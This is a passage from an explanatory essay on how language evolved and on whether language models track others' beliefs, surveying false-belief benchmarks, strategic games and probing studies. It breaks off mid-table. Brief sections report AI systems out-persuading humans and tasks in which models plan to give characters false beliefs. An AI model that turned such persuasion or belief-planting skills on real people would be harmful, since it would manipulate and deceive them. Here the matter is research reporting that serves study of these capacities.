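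If, as Heyes argues, every generation learns about beliefs from the one before, somebody must once have worked them out without a teacher. The younger Nicaraguan signers may have come close to doing so, since the older signers they learned from had few signs for mental states and mostly failed the false-belief test. But the younger signers could talk to each other in a language that was already several years old.

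## The case that syntax was the rare part

The younger Nicaraguan signers enriched the language they learned from the first signers. To many linguists, this suggests that children have their own capacity for grammar, and that this capacity is what other species lack. If so, apes could be quite good at reading minds and still have no language, because they cannot build sentences.

### Building a sentence with Merge

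Chomsky's operation Merge takes two items and puts them together as a set. Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014), in *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, a paper that Chomsky co-wrote, stress that Merge can also apply to its own output. "Sally thinks that Anne moved the marble" grows from the inside out:

1. {the, marble}
2. {moved, {the, marble}}
3. {Anne, {moved, {the, marble}}}
4. {that, {Anne, {moved, {the, marble}}}}
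5. {thinks, {that, {Anne, {moved, {the, marble}}}}}
6. {Sally, {thinks, {that, {Anne, {moved, {the, marble}}}}}}

Syntax can put one set of words inside another, and that set inside a third, without limit. Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002), in *The Faculty of Language*, point out that there is no longest sentence, because putting "Mary thinks that" in front of any sentence makes a longer one.

The sets have no order, so {the, marble} and {marble, the} are the same. On Chomsky's view, people add word order when they speak or sign, and the meaning depends on the grouping. "Old men and women" can be grouped as {old, {men, {and, women}}}, in which case everyone is old, or as {{old, men}, {and, women}}, in which case the women may be young.

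Merge can also combine a set with something already inside it. In "Guess what boys eat", it first builds {boys, {eat, what}}, just as it would build {boys, {eat, apples}}. It then combines that set with the "what" inside it, which gives {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. English speakers pronounce only the first "what", but the silent one marks the thing eaten.

Linguists call this displacement, and Bolhuis and his co-authors note that it makes sentences harder to process and communicate with, because the hearer has to find the gap. They see it as a natural result of letting Merge apply freely. That fits better with a system that evolved for thinking than with one that evolved for talking. But speakers leave out many things that a hearer can recover, as in "She did it", so a silent "what" is not strong evidence that language didn't evolve for communication.

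### The recursion hypothesis

Hauser and his co-authors distinguish two senses of the language faculty. The broad faculty includes the systems for hearing and producing signals, and those for concepts and intentions. The narrow faculty is the abstract system that computes sentences. They propose that it contains only recursion, the ability to apply an operation to its own results, together with its links to the other systems. In the strongest form of the hypothesis, animals share everything else and differ from humans only in degree. Hauser and his co-authors call the proposal tentative and testable.

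Part of the evidence comes from counting. Chimpanzees took years to learn the numerals up to nine, and each new numeral took as long as the one before. Children who have learned "one", "two" and "three" realise at about three and a half how the list works, and then don't have to learn the rest one by one. The teaching also differed. Children usually recite the list before they know what the words mean, while the apes learned the meanings one at a time.

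Fitch and Hauser also played sequences of syllables to cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys. The tamarins learned a simple local pattern, but not a rule that a run of A syllables must come before an equally long run of B syllables, as in AABB. Human adults learned this rule quickly. However, a listener could follow the rule by counting syllables, without nesting anything. In 2010 the journal *Cognition* retracted another of Hauser's tamarin studies, which the 2002 article had also cited.

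Hauser and his co-authors place theory of mind in the broad faculty of language. When they wrote, experiments with chimpanzees had given conflicting results, and they drew no firm conclusion. Later evidence that apes keep track of what a rival has seen fits their hypothesis, because it suggests that mind-reading is evolutionarily old. The motive to inform others is harder to reconcile with the strongest form of the hypothesis, because one-year-olds seem to have this motive and nobody has shown that apes do.

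Pinker and Jackendoff (2005) called the claim about recursion "very strong". Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky replied in *Evolution of Language Faculty* that it was a hypothesis about one core component of language, not a conclusion about language as a whole. In their original article, they had already noted that children learn words very fast and can use them to talk about anything they can think of. They allowed that words might therefore be distinctively human too, in which case recursion would not be the only new part of language.

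### One small change, and thought before talk

In *Why Only Us* (2016), Robert Berwick and Chomsky found it plausible that "some small rewiring of the brain" produced Merge in one person or a few. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* reports that they dated this change to about 80,000 years ago, in Africa, and that they thought the new inner language became connected to speech only "at some later stage".

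Bolhuis and colleagues give several reasons to think the capacity for language emerged late and suddenly. The earliest undisputed symbolic objects, such as pierced shell beads, are about 100,000 years old, well after anatomically modern humans appeared. Any healthy child can learn any human language, so the capacity doesn't seem to have changed since human populations spread out. And if grammar comes down to Merge, only one new operation had to evolve. They admit the thesis is "far from being established".

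On this account, the first person with Merge had nobody to talk to and used it to think. Communication is "largely irrelevant" to the origin of language, although it may help explain why language lasted and how languages change. Cooperation and mind-reading would be either abilities our ancestors already had or influences on how people later used grammar. Scott-Phillips reverses the order, putting ostensive communication before languages.

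Berwick and Chomsky argued that Merge could not have evolved in small steps, because a system either yields infinitely many expressions or it doesn't. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, reply that an operation can be simple to describe and still need many changes in brains and genes. They point out that half-bipedalism is hard to imagine too, but nobody concludes that a single mutation made our ancestors walk upright. They also cite a population-genetics model in which several mutations with small benefits were much more likely than one with a huge benefit. They suggest that Merge may have evolved in two steps, first joining separate items and only later reusing an item from inside a set.

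Berwick and Chomsky (2019) give a good answer to the two-step suggestion in *All or nothing*. Plain Merge joins any two items, so a version that joins only separate items needs an extra restriction. That makes it more complicated than plain Merge and an odd starting point. But they agree that a simple operation need not have a simple evolutionary history, and that many steps came before Merge. They do not address the population-genetics model. The single small change remains a conjecture, and the archaeological evidence for it is weaker than it was. Martins and Boeckx cite evidence that modern humans emerged from several populations across Africa, and that other human species made some of the objects once taken as signs of modern minds.

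### Two calls in a row

If unlimited combination is new in humans, apes should have at most a limited version. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, looked for such a version in wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Mélissa Berthet recorded about 700 calls and call combinations. For each, she filled in a checklist of more than 300 details, such as whether the caller was feeding and how others reacted. The team then mapped the calls statistically, placing those from similar situations close together, and treated each call's position as its meaning.

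The researchers counted a combination of bonobo calls as compositional if its meaning was related to the meanings of its parts. The University of Zurich's *Bonobos Combine Calls in Similar Ways to Human Language* explains the two kinds they distinguished. A "blond dancer" is both blond and a dancer, so the phrase is trivially compositional. A "bad dancer" need not be a bad person, because "bad" modifies "dancer", so the phrase is nontrivially compositional. Four bonobo combinations were compositional, three of them nontrivially. In one of these, a peep (roughly "I would like to") comes before a whistle (roughly "let's stay together"), and bonobos use the pair in tense moments such as dominance displays.

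None of this is recursion, which would require the peep-whistle to combine as a unit with another call, and the result to combine again.

Even the weaker claim is in doubt. Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, observes that Berthet and her co-authors identified no general rule for deriving the meaning of the bonobos' combinations from their parts. Bonobos might simply have learned each pair as a unit, as English speakers learn "break a leg". People's understanding of new phrases shows that they do more than this. Someone who knows "bad dancer" and "mopper" will understand "bad mopper" the first time she hears it. Nobody has run a comparable test on bonobos. Scott-Phillips told a reporter for Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* that he thinks bacteria, which signal with combinations of molecules,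 would also meet most of the method's criteria.

The most serious criticism is statistical. In *Structure without semantics*, Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) fed the same procedure random data in which calls were unrelated to situations. In 34.5% of runs, at least one comparison was still significant. When they kept the gaps in the original records in place, the figure rose to 84.3%. They then shuffled the labels on the real calls 10,000 times and rebuilt the map each time. About 26% of the shuffled versions separated the call types at least as well as the true labels.

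That last test is a coarse check of whether call types differ at all in their circumstances, so a negative result casts doubt on the team's dictionary of single calls as well as the combinations. Most of the 300-odd details may have nothing to do with meaning and obscure the few that do. The study no longer gives much reason to think that bonobos combine meanings, but it doesn't show that they can't.

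### Why say it out loud?

A grammar that evolved for private thought would not by itself explain how people came to talk to each other. Suppose a woman 80,000 years ago could think "the leopard that killed my brother sleeps by the river", and nobody else could think anything so complex. She would have no reason to expect anyone to understand her, and no shared words to say it in. Even if her children inherited Merge, they would still have to want to tell each other things.

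Chomskyans reply that Merge would have been useful before anyone spoke. Bolhuis and colleagues think it could have given the first people who had it a large competitive advantage. Someone who can combine ideas freely can presumably plan better, and so leave more children. Once several people in a group had the same inner language, they could communicate in it using voices, ears and hands that had evolved long before. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* criticizes this two-stage process as oddly elaborate for a theory whose proponents value simplicity.

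The reply explains how Merge could spread, but it assumes the wish to share. Chimpanzees also have voices, hands and some idea of what others know, yet they don't tell each other where the food is. The man with severe aphasia who still solved false-belief problems is another difficulty, at least for anyone who thinks complex thought depends on grammar. A Chomskyan can answer that the damage left his inner language intact but cut it off from speech. But then it is hard to say what evidence from patients could count against the theory.

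### What language models add

In 2002 Hauser and his co-authors wrote that no known general learning mechanism could acquire a natural language from evidence alone, and that the prospects of finding one seemed "rather dim". Language models now write grammatical English without having Merge built in.

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguish formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. Formal competence is enough to tell that "It's cold in here" is good English and "It's here in cold" is not, but recognizing that the speaker may want the window shut takes functional competence. They judged the models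 of the time to be strong in formal competence and patchy in functional competence. Later models have improved a good deal in functional competence, but developers put much extra training into that, whereas the models learned grammar largely by predicting text.

One objection is that these models are trained on thousands of times more words than any child hears. Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, has limited entrants to at most 100 million words of training text, roughly what a child encounters by early adolescence. Many of its tests check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The winners of the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words. But the winners had trained on the same text many times, and in 2024 the organisers found that entries using more computation tended to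 do better. For the 2025 round, the organisers allowed at most ten passes through the text.

Chomsky replies that learning from finished text shows nothing about how humans came to have language. In a 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that language models learn languages impossible for humans as easily as real ones, so they can't explain why human languages are the way they are. Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this by scrambling English according to unnatural rules, and found that a small model learned the scrambled versions less well than normal English. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025) then tried more languages and more kinds of scrambling. In most cases the model learned the real language and its impossible counterpart equally easily, which favours Chomsky's argument.

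He is also right about evolution. The sentences in a training set already have the structure that people gave them, so a model that learns this structure did not have to invent it. The models do weaken the argument that children could not learn grammar unless much of it were built in. Without that argument, the case for syntax as the rare part depends more on the comparison with animals.

### No single key

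Martins and Boeckx prefer to break language into "a mosaic of less exceptional ingredients", each with its own history. Jackendoff and Pinker (2005) suggest what some of these ingredients might be. They think the power to combine is spread across words and constructions rather than confined to one central operation. A construction can be as specific as "the more you eat, the more you want", a pattern English speakers often reuse with new words.

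*Human language evolution* traces Merge to the way people handle objects. A child who puts a small cup into a medium one and then puts the pair into a large one is treating the result of the first action as a unit in the second. Bolhuis and colleagues reject the comparison, arguing that sequences of movements are more like the letters of the alphabet than the words of a sentence. Even if the proposal is right, it remains to be explained why only humans extended this ability to language.

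Arnon and colleagues also see language as a mosaic, but some of its parts can still be rare. Unlimited embedding and the wish to inform are the two that researchers have had most trouble finding in other animals, and each is more useful with the other. Without grammar, someone will struggle to explain which leopard she saw yesterday, but she has little use for a sentence about it unless she wants to inform others. The two could have evolved together in small steps, none of them very unlikely, which would also fit the limit on how many improbable steps can have come so late in the history of life.

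## Whether language models track what others believe and know

Text often describes what people want, what they hide and what they get wrong, so a model that learned grammar by predicting text may also have learned something about minds. Researchers first tested this with the false-belief tasks that psychologists give to children.

### The first tests, 2023 and 2024

These early results come from models that are now several generations old, but the objections to the results also apply to newer tests.

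In 2023 Michal Kosinski found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did very well on false-belief tasks. Chen, Wu and colleagues recount in *ToMBench* (2024) that this suggested theory of mind had emerged in the models without anyone building it in. One worry was contamination, meaning that the models had trained on the test items or close copies of them. The Sally-Anne task appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model could have memorised the answer. For the 2024 version of his study, Kosinski therefore used forty new tasks, written by a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. According to Keller and Eisenmann, GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do.

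Tomer Ullman objected that small changes to a task could ruin a model's performance. One of his examples starts from a classic item about a mislabelled bag.

| | Original item | Altered item |
|---|---|---|
| What a woman finds | A bag of popcorn with the label "chocolate", which she can't see into | A transparent bag of popcorn with the label "chocolate" |
| What she will think is inside | Chocolate | Popcorn |
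| The kind of answer GPT-3.5 gave | Chocolate | Chocolate |

Someone who keeps track of what the woman can see is unlikely to make this mistake. Ullman concluded that the models probably did not have theory of mind.

Pi and colleagues (2025) replied that many of these errors come from a poor understanding of the physical world. The errors often disappeared when they stated explicitly that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. This reply is partly convincing, because the apes in Kano's experiment also had to learn by looking that they could see through one of the cloth screens, and a model trained only on text has no such experience. But the word "transparent" is common enough in text that a model that understood it well shouldn't need the hint.

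James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with human participants on a set of tests. GPT-4 matched them on false-belief tasks and was better at understanding irony and other non-literal remarks. Critics again suspected contamination because the tests came from earlier publications. Chen and colleagues wrote new items for *ToMBench* to avoid this problem, and GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people. In another study, GPT-4 passed the standard second-order Sally-Anne task but did not always pass reworded versions.

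### Answering questions and using the answers

All of these tests consist of questions about a story. In the position paper *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that these tests measure the wrong thing. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to answer questions like these, from functional theory of mind, which is using inferences about others' mental states to make one's own choices.

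Suppose a model plays rock-paper-scissors against someone who has chosen rock twenty times in a row. If it correctly answers "rock" when asked what she will do next, it has succeeded in the literal sense. To succeed in the functional sense, it also has to play paper. Riemer and colleagues had models play simple games like this with very simple partners, and found that a model could predict well but play poorly, or the reverse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the knowing-doing gap.

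Children seem to develop in the opposite order. One-year-olds point out a fallen object to an adult who hasn't seen where it went, years before they can say where Sally will look for her marble. A test made of questions is therefore likely to underestimate small children, who have trouble with the questions, and may overestimate a model, which has trained on far more questions and answers than any child hears.

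### Right answers and wrong beliefs

The usual questions test only part of even literal theory of mind. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob has left. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box. But the same model may fail to infer that Bob should also believe Alice thinks the ball is in the box, since he didn't see her move it.

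Bawatneh and colleagues therefore had models list everything that each character in a story believes. They took 895 stories from *ToMBench* and compared each model's list with a reference list. The score combines precision (*P*), the share of the model's beliefs that match the reference, with recall (*R*), the share of the reference beliefs that the model found:

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If the reference contains 30 beliefs and a model lists 20, of which 15 are in the reference, then *P* is 0.75, *R* is 0.5 and *F*₁ is 0.6. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an *F*₁ of 0.62. Models were better at listing the facts of a story than at working out which characters knew them. When they had to classify beliefs already on the list, the best overall accuracy was 86%, but no model got above 75% at telling whether a piece of knowledge was private, shared or public.

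Answering questions about a story and listing its characters' beliefs turned out to be quite different skills. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, wrote the second-best lists but was the worst of nine models at answering *ToMBench*'s questions about the same stories. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but still said a character knew about something that had happened while he was away.

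The scores are hard to interpret. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists, and its lists scored only 0.73 against human ones on a small set of stories. GPT-5 judged which beliefs matched, and scores rose by 14 to 19 percentage points when Bawatneh and colleagues used a different model as the judge. The main results also include no human score, and people may not do very well at this task. Lewis's account of common ground suggests that people can rely on shared evidence without spelling out everything each person believes, so a reader who understands the story perfectly might leave many beliefs off her list.

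### Giving Sally a false belief

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, turned the Sally-Anne task into a test of functional theory of mind. The player has to bring about a false belief by moving people and objects around, without telling anyone anything. One example has three goals: Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, Olivia is in the cafeteria, and the laptop is in reception. The solution is to

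1. bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, so that she sees it there;
2. send Olivia to the cafeteria;
3. move the laptop to reception.

Moving the laptop before sending Olivia away would spoil the plan, because she would see it being moved. Harder tasks combined up to three such sets of goals, and some required second-order beliefs, such as making Liam believe that Ava believes something false.

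The 600 tasks were set in places such as a hospital and a wedding reception, and 440 involved false beliefs. Slater and colleagues also wrote a question-and-answer version of each task, in which the model reads a story where the goals are achieved and says who believes what. The table gives the share of false-belief tasks that each player got completely right.

| | Answering the questions | Bringing the beliefs about |
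|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| People | not tested | 55% |

The gap between answering and acting is large for three of these models but absent for GPT-5, which completed 74 tasks despite getting at least one matching question wrong for each. Slater and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that training models to act as agents, which developers increasingly do, may make them better at problems that call for action.

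The human score comes from 40 people recruited online, who each did 15 tasks after passing two practice tasks. They dragged pictures around a screen because an earlier group had struggled with the text version that the models used. People with more practice or a stronger reason to succeed might do better. The setting, such as a hospital or a wedding, doesn't change which plans work, but GPT-5's results varied more from one setting to another than the participants' did.

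### Outguessing an opponent

In competitive games, a player has to predict an opponent who is also predicting her. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two such games. In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when she doesn't. People and models played 150 rounds as the employee against a program that tracked their choices and accounted for how its own choices would affect their expectations.

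GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points a round and people about 27, too small a difference to rule out chance. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.1 averaged only 18.5, because it shirked in about 95% of rounds. But when told to predict the employer's move before choosing, it worked in nearly half the rounds and averaged 27.8. The same instruction raised DeepSeek's average from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4.

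GPT-4.1 may have been able to predict its opponent's choices all along and only needed a reminder, since its predictions were better than chance. DeepSeek and Gemini earned more even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. These two models may have benefited mainly from becoming less predictable, because players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more.

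The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with the letters J, Q and Z in place of the usual names. The opponents were programs at three levels. The lowest did not reason about the player, and each higher level added a step of reasoning about what the player would do. The best response is to think exactly one step further than the opponent. GPT-5 scored higher than people at every level, and its scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's scores fell slightly.

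Sohail and colleagues point out that the comparison was not quite fair, because the models had a record of the last ten rounds and no time limit, while people had to rely on memory and choose within three seconds. An opponent that follows a fixed program also leaves patterns in its moves, and a player with a record of those moves might find the patterns without considering what the opponent expects. GPT-5's win is good evidence that it can adapt its choices to another player, but weaker evidence that it does so by attributing beliefs to that player.

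### Choosing the same word without talking

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested cooperation. They used Schelling points, options that people settle on without communicating because each expects the other to settle on them too. Two copies of a model play a tailor and a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and win if they choose the same one. The best choice depends on who knows what:

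- If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "stitches", which has to do with both jobs.
- If the tailor knows that her partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about her, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon can't be expected to think of tailoring, and both players know this.
- If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose "bicycle", because it has nothing to do with either job.

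Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten pairs of professions. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations. When only one player knew the other's profession, most of the other models succeeded in about 20 to 30% of games. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in about 6% of games. The usual mistake was for the tailor to choose "fabric" or "stitches", as though the surgeon also knew her profession. When neither player knew the other's profession, nearly every model did badly, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was told to think about what the other player knew.

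Treating one's own knowledge as shared is a serious error for anyone who relies on common ground. However, the test provides limited evidence about the strongest models. Most of the 14 were small, and the clear winner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also generated the word lists, which may have made the associations easier for it to identify. Rocca and colleagues haven't yet tested people, which matters most for the last situation, where a human tailor and surgeon might well fail to agree on "bicycle".

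### Knowing who needs to be told

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts several agents in a simulated house. Each agent has private information and may be unable to enter some rooms or send more than a few messages. To succeed, an agent has to work out what its partners don't know and tell the right one. The researchers discarded any task that the agents couldn't complete even when every agent had all the information, so the remaining failures shouldn't come from trouble with moving objects around.

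At the end of each run, the agents also answered questions about what their partners knew. The table gives average success rates for four of the seven models on a standard and a hard set of tasks.

| | Standard: completed the task | Standard: answered correctly | Hard: completed the task | Hard: answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
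| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task in all three runs, while the models answered 45% of the questions about those tasks correctly. This exaggerates the gap, because the answers didn't have to be right three times in a row. If runs are independent, a model that succeeds in 6.7% of them will succeed three times in a row about 3 times in 10,000. It is fairer to compare the 6.7% of runs in which Gemini Pro succeeded with the 63.3% of questions it answered correctly, which is still a big difference.

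But on the standard tasks, both Gemini models completed the task more often than they answered correctly. The gap between answering and acting on the hard tasks may partly reflect how those tasks were generated. The program worked mostly from examples that current models had failed, so it favoured situations in which models act badly, whether or not they answer well. In the failures that Juneja and colleagues examined by hand, agents withheld information a partner needed, sent messages to the wrong partner or forgot what a partner could not do.

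### Whether persuasion requires mind-reading

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Persuading someone means changing what they believe or want, so these results may look like the strongest evidence of functional theory of mind so far.

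Persuasion can work without mind-reading, though. A leaflet can persuade readers without containing a model of any of them. Its author may have thought about her readers, but she could also have tested a hundred leaflets and kept the one that raised the most money. Post-training somewhat resembles this second method, because it makes a language model more likely to produce the kind of answers that people have rated highly. A language model may also persuade simply because it can draw on more relevant facts than a canvasser can.

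An experiment could separate these explanations by varying whom the system tries to persuade. One potential donor might think the charity wastes money, while another trusts it but is worried about her rent. A canvasser who understands them will talk to the first about the charity's accounts and to the second about giving a small amount. If a system adapts this way, and is less persuasive when it cannot learn what the person thinks, then tracking beliefs is part of how it persuades. If it does equally well with one message for everybody, tracking individuals' beliefs contributes little.

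Deception raises the same issue. Keller and Eisenmann cite the argument that deceiving someone requires theory of mind, because the deceiver must include the other's false belief in the plan. This holds only for planned deception. Some orchids deceive male wasps into pollinating them by looking like female wasps, yet orchids have no theory of mind. The tasks in which a player hides a laptop from Olivia are more informative than success at persuasion, because each task specifies a false belief and the player has to plan the steps that lead to it.

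### No capacity, fragile capacity or a poor test

A model may fail one of these tests because it can't track beliefs, because it can track them only some of the time, or because the test is bad. Inability is a plausible explanation for the weakest models' failures. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, didn't complete any of the 440 false-belief tasks in Slater's study and answered all the questions correctly for only 32 of them.

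The results for stronger models fit a fragile capacity better than a missing one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better at choosing "bicycle" when the instructions told it to think about what the other player knew. That instruction contained no new information about the other player, so the model must already have had what it needed to find the answer. Performance also differed between settings, whereas a model that couldn't plan for false beliefs at all would fail in every one. The fragility is still a limitation, because nobody provides such reminders in ordinary conversation. For example, a host who hears "It's cold in here" has to realise for himself that his guest may want something.

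Some failures reflect the test more than the model. In a talk summarised by Alon, Barnby and colleagues in *ToM4AI 2026*, the psychologist Geoff Bird called on AI researchers to abandon inadequate tests and argued that what matters most is whether an individual's performance carries over from one context to another. Scores also depend heavily on how researchers choose their questions. In a 2024 study, Sclar and colleagues used a search program to find stories that models got wrong, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on some sets. Slater and colleagues built their questions on the same framework but didn't search for hard ones, and newer models got most of them right. Such a search can reveal weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often a model goes wrong in normal use. It would presumably also find stories that confuse people.

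### Capacity, memory or shortcut

Success is just as ambiguous, because a model may have memorised the answers to the Sally-Anne task and other published test questions. This problem gets worse with time. The questions in *ToMBench* were new in early 2024, but they may now be in the training data for new models. Memorisation is a poor explanation for success in newer tests that require action, because no text contains the right move against an opponent who is reacting to the previous ten rounds, or the steps that will satisfy a newly generated combination of goals.

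It is harder to rule out that models use a shortcut. *ToMBench* mentions Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioners' unintentional cues. A model might simply use the rule that people think an object is where they last saw it, as Krupenye's apes may have done. That rule would also work for many of the laptop tasks. Slater and colleagues told their human participants something similar, that characters believe only what they directly observe.

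Still, a player who plans with this rule has to apply it to several people at once, keep each person's view separate from the facts, and sometimes apply it to what one character thinks another has seen. As in the dispute over apes, the more elaborate the shortcut has to be, the weaker it is as an explanation. Mistaken identity, as with the neighbour who is a masked burglar, would be a harder test for models too, because this rule doesn't cover it. The story would have to be new, since masked burglars are common in fiction.

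On this evidence, GPT-5 behaves as though it has some theory of mind, at least about who has seen what in a simple setting. Behaviour alone can't establish what happens inside the network, but Sohail and colleagues note that researchers have found activity in some open models that corresponds to taking another's perspective. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are among the newest models in these tests, and developers have since released stronger ones. GPT-5 was so far ahead of the other models in Slater's study that a failure by any tested model is weak evidence about its successors.

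## How predicting text could teach a model about minds

If GPT-5 keeps track of who has seen what, it learned to do so in training, since nobody programmed it to. Training begins with predicting the next piece of text. The usual explanation of how this could teach a model about minds is that what people write depends on what they and their characters believe, so a model that infers those beliefs can make better predictions.

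### The next word after "she looks in the"

Suppose a training text contains this story:

> Nina puts her passport in the drawer and goes for a run. While she is out, Omar moves it to the suitcase. Nina comes home and wants her passport. She looks in the

Most writers would continue with "drawer". Counting words doesn't help predict this, because "drawer" and "suitcase" each appear once. The suitcase is both the last place mentioned and where the passport really is. The only thing that favours "drawer" is that Nina didn't see Omar move the passport. If she had watched him from the doorway, the next word would probably be "suitcase".

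In pretraining, a model's penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that word. Suppose "drawer" comes next in 90% of such stories and "suitcase" in the rest. A model that can't choose between them gives each a probability of 1/2, and its penalty is always

−log₂(1/2) = 1 bit.

A model that gives "drawer" a probability of 0.9 has an average penalty of

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

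A model that is equally confident in the passport's real location has an average penalty of about 3 bits. Training adjusts the network to lower the penalty, so it tends to strengthen anything in the network that can represent what Nina has seen. But this lowers the penalty by only half a bit on one word, and most passages contain no such word. A small model can lower its penalty much more by improving its spelling and grammar, so it would probably learn this late, if at all.

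### Guessing who wrote the text

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, applies the same reasoning to authors. He claims that language models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of the people in it, and that these representations affect what a model writes, much as a person's state of mind affects what she says. For example, to continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model has to predict what else someone who believes rutabagas are sentient would believe, even though few authors hold that belief.

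Andreas demonstrated the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. Each article was a list of ten statements by one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles. He could then identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When he set the internal state to the average for the first kind of author, the network wrote like that kind of author 89% of the time.

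The network as a whole had no consistent view of the world, since it could continue one article as one kind of author would and the next as another would. Andreas therefore regards it as something that can imitate an agent that intends to communicate, but not as such an agent itself.

He also describes a real case from 2017, in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network came to indicate whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network generate favourable or unfavourable reviews.

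The encyclopedia made the task easy, because only the author's beliefs linked one statement in an article to the next. Ordinary text contains many other clues. Andreas says that the findings he reviews cover only narrow aspects of belief and intention, and he gives examples of failure, including a model of the time that continued "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by saying that she had always made it for the narrator as a child.

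### Whether word statistics are enough

Sceptics think the model relies entirely on the other clues. On their view, it writes "drawer" because similar passages in its training text continued in a similar way, and nothing in the network represents what Nina believes. The best-known label for this view comes from Emily Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. Both sides agree that a model has only the statistics of text to learn from during pretraining, but they disagree about whether it builds anything like a representation of belief from them.

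In February 2026, Trott, Taylor and colleagues, in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, reported how far 41 models with publicly available weights get on such a task. In one story, David stores wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the". In other versions, David is there when she moves it. Each place appears twice, and the researchers varied which came first and which came last, so a model could not succeed by counting mentions or choosing the latest one. For each of 192 passages they calculated

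log *P*(garage) − log *P*(fridge),

which is positive if the model favours the original place. They counted a model as sensitive to David's knowledge if this number changed reliably depending on whether he had seen the move.

Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive. Average accuracy was 56%, the best model reached 74.5%, and people who each read a single passage were right about 83% of the time. A model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) scored about 8 percentage points higher on average, but the best model was less than half as large as the largest. The amount of training text had no reliable effect.

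Both models and people chose the original place more often after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". Perhaps this is because "thinks" suggests that he is wrong. A speaker who knew the wine was in the garage would have less reason to mention what David thinks.

The word "thinks" affected people's answers about as much as it affected the 41 models' on average, so the statistics of text could be enough to explain its effect. But what David had seen made a bigger difference to people's answers than to any model's. Trott and colleagues conclude that text statistics, as these models capture them, account for only part of people's sensitivity to what others know.

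That conclusion may not hold for stronger models. The researchers deliberately left out the leading commercial ones, whose developers disclose little about their training. They tried several open models of around 70 billion parameters, but these did no better than the best of the 41. The study measures only the models' predictions, so it can't show whether the 14 sensitive models represent beliefs or use subtler patterns in the words.

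### Reading beliefs out of a network

Researchers can look inside a network with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used probes on Mistral-7B, a fairly small model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Each story was followed by a statement, in this case about what was in the pitcher, that could be true in fact, true according to Noor, both or neither.

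| | "It contains oat milk" | "It contains almond milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor saw the swap | False in fact, false to Noor | True in fact, true to Noor |
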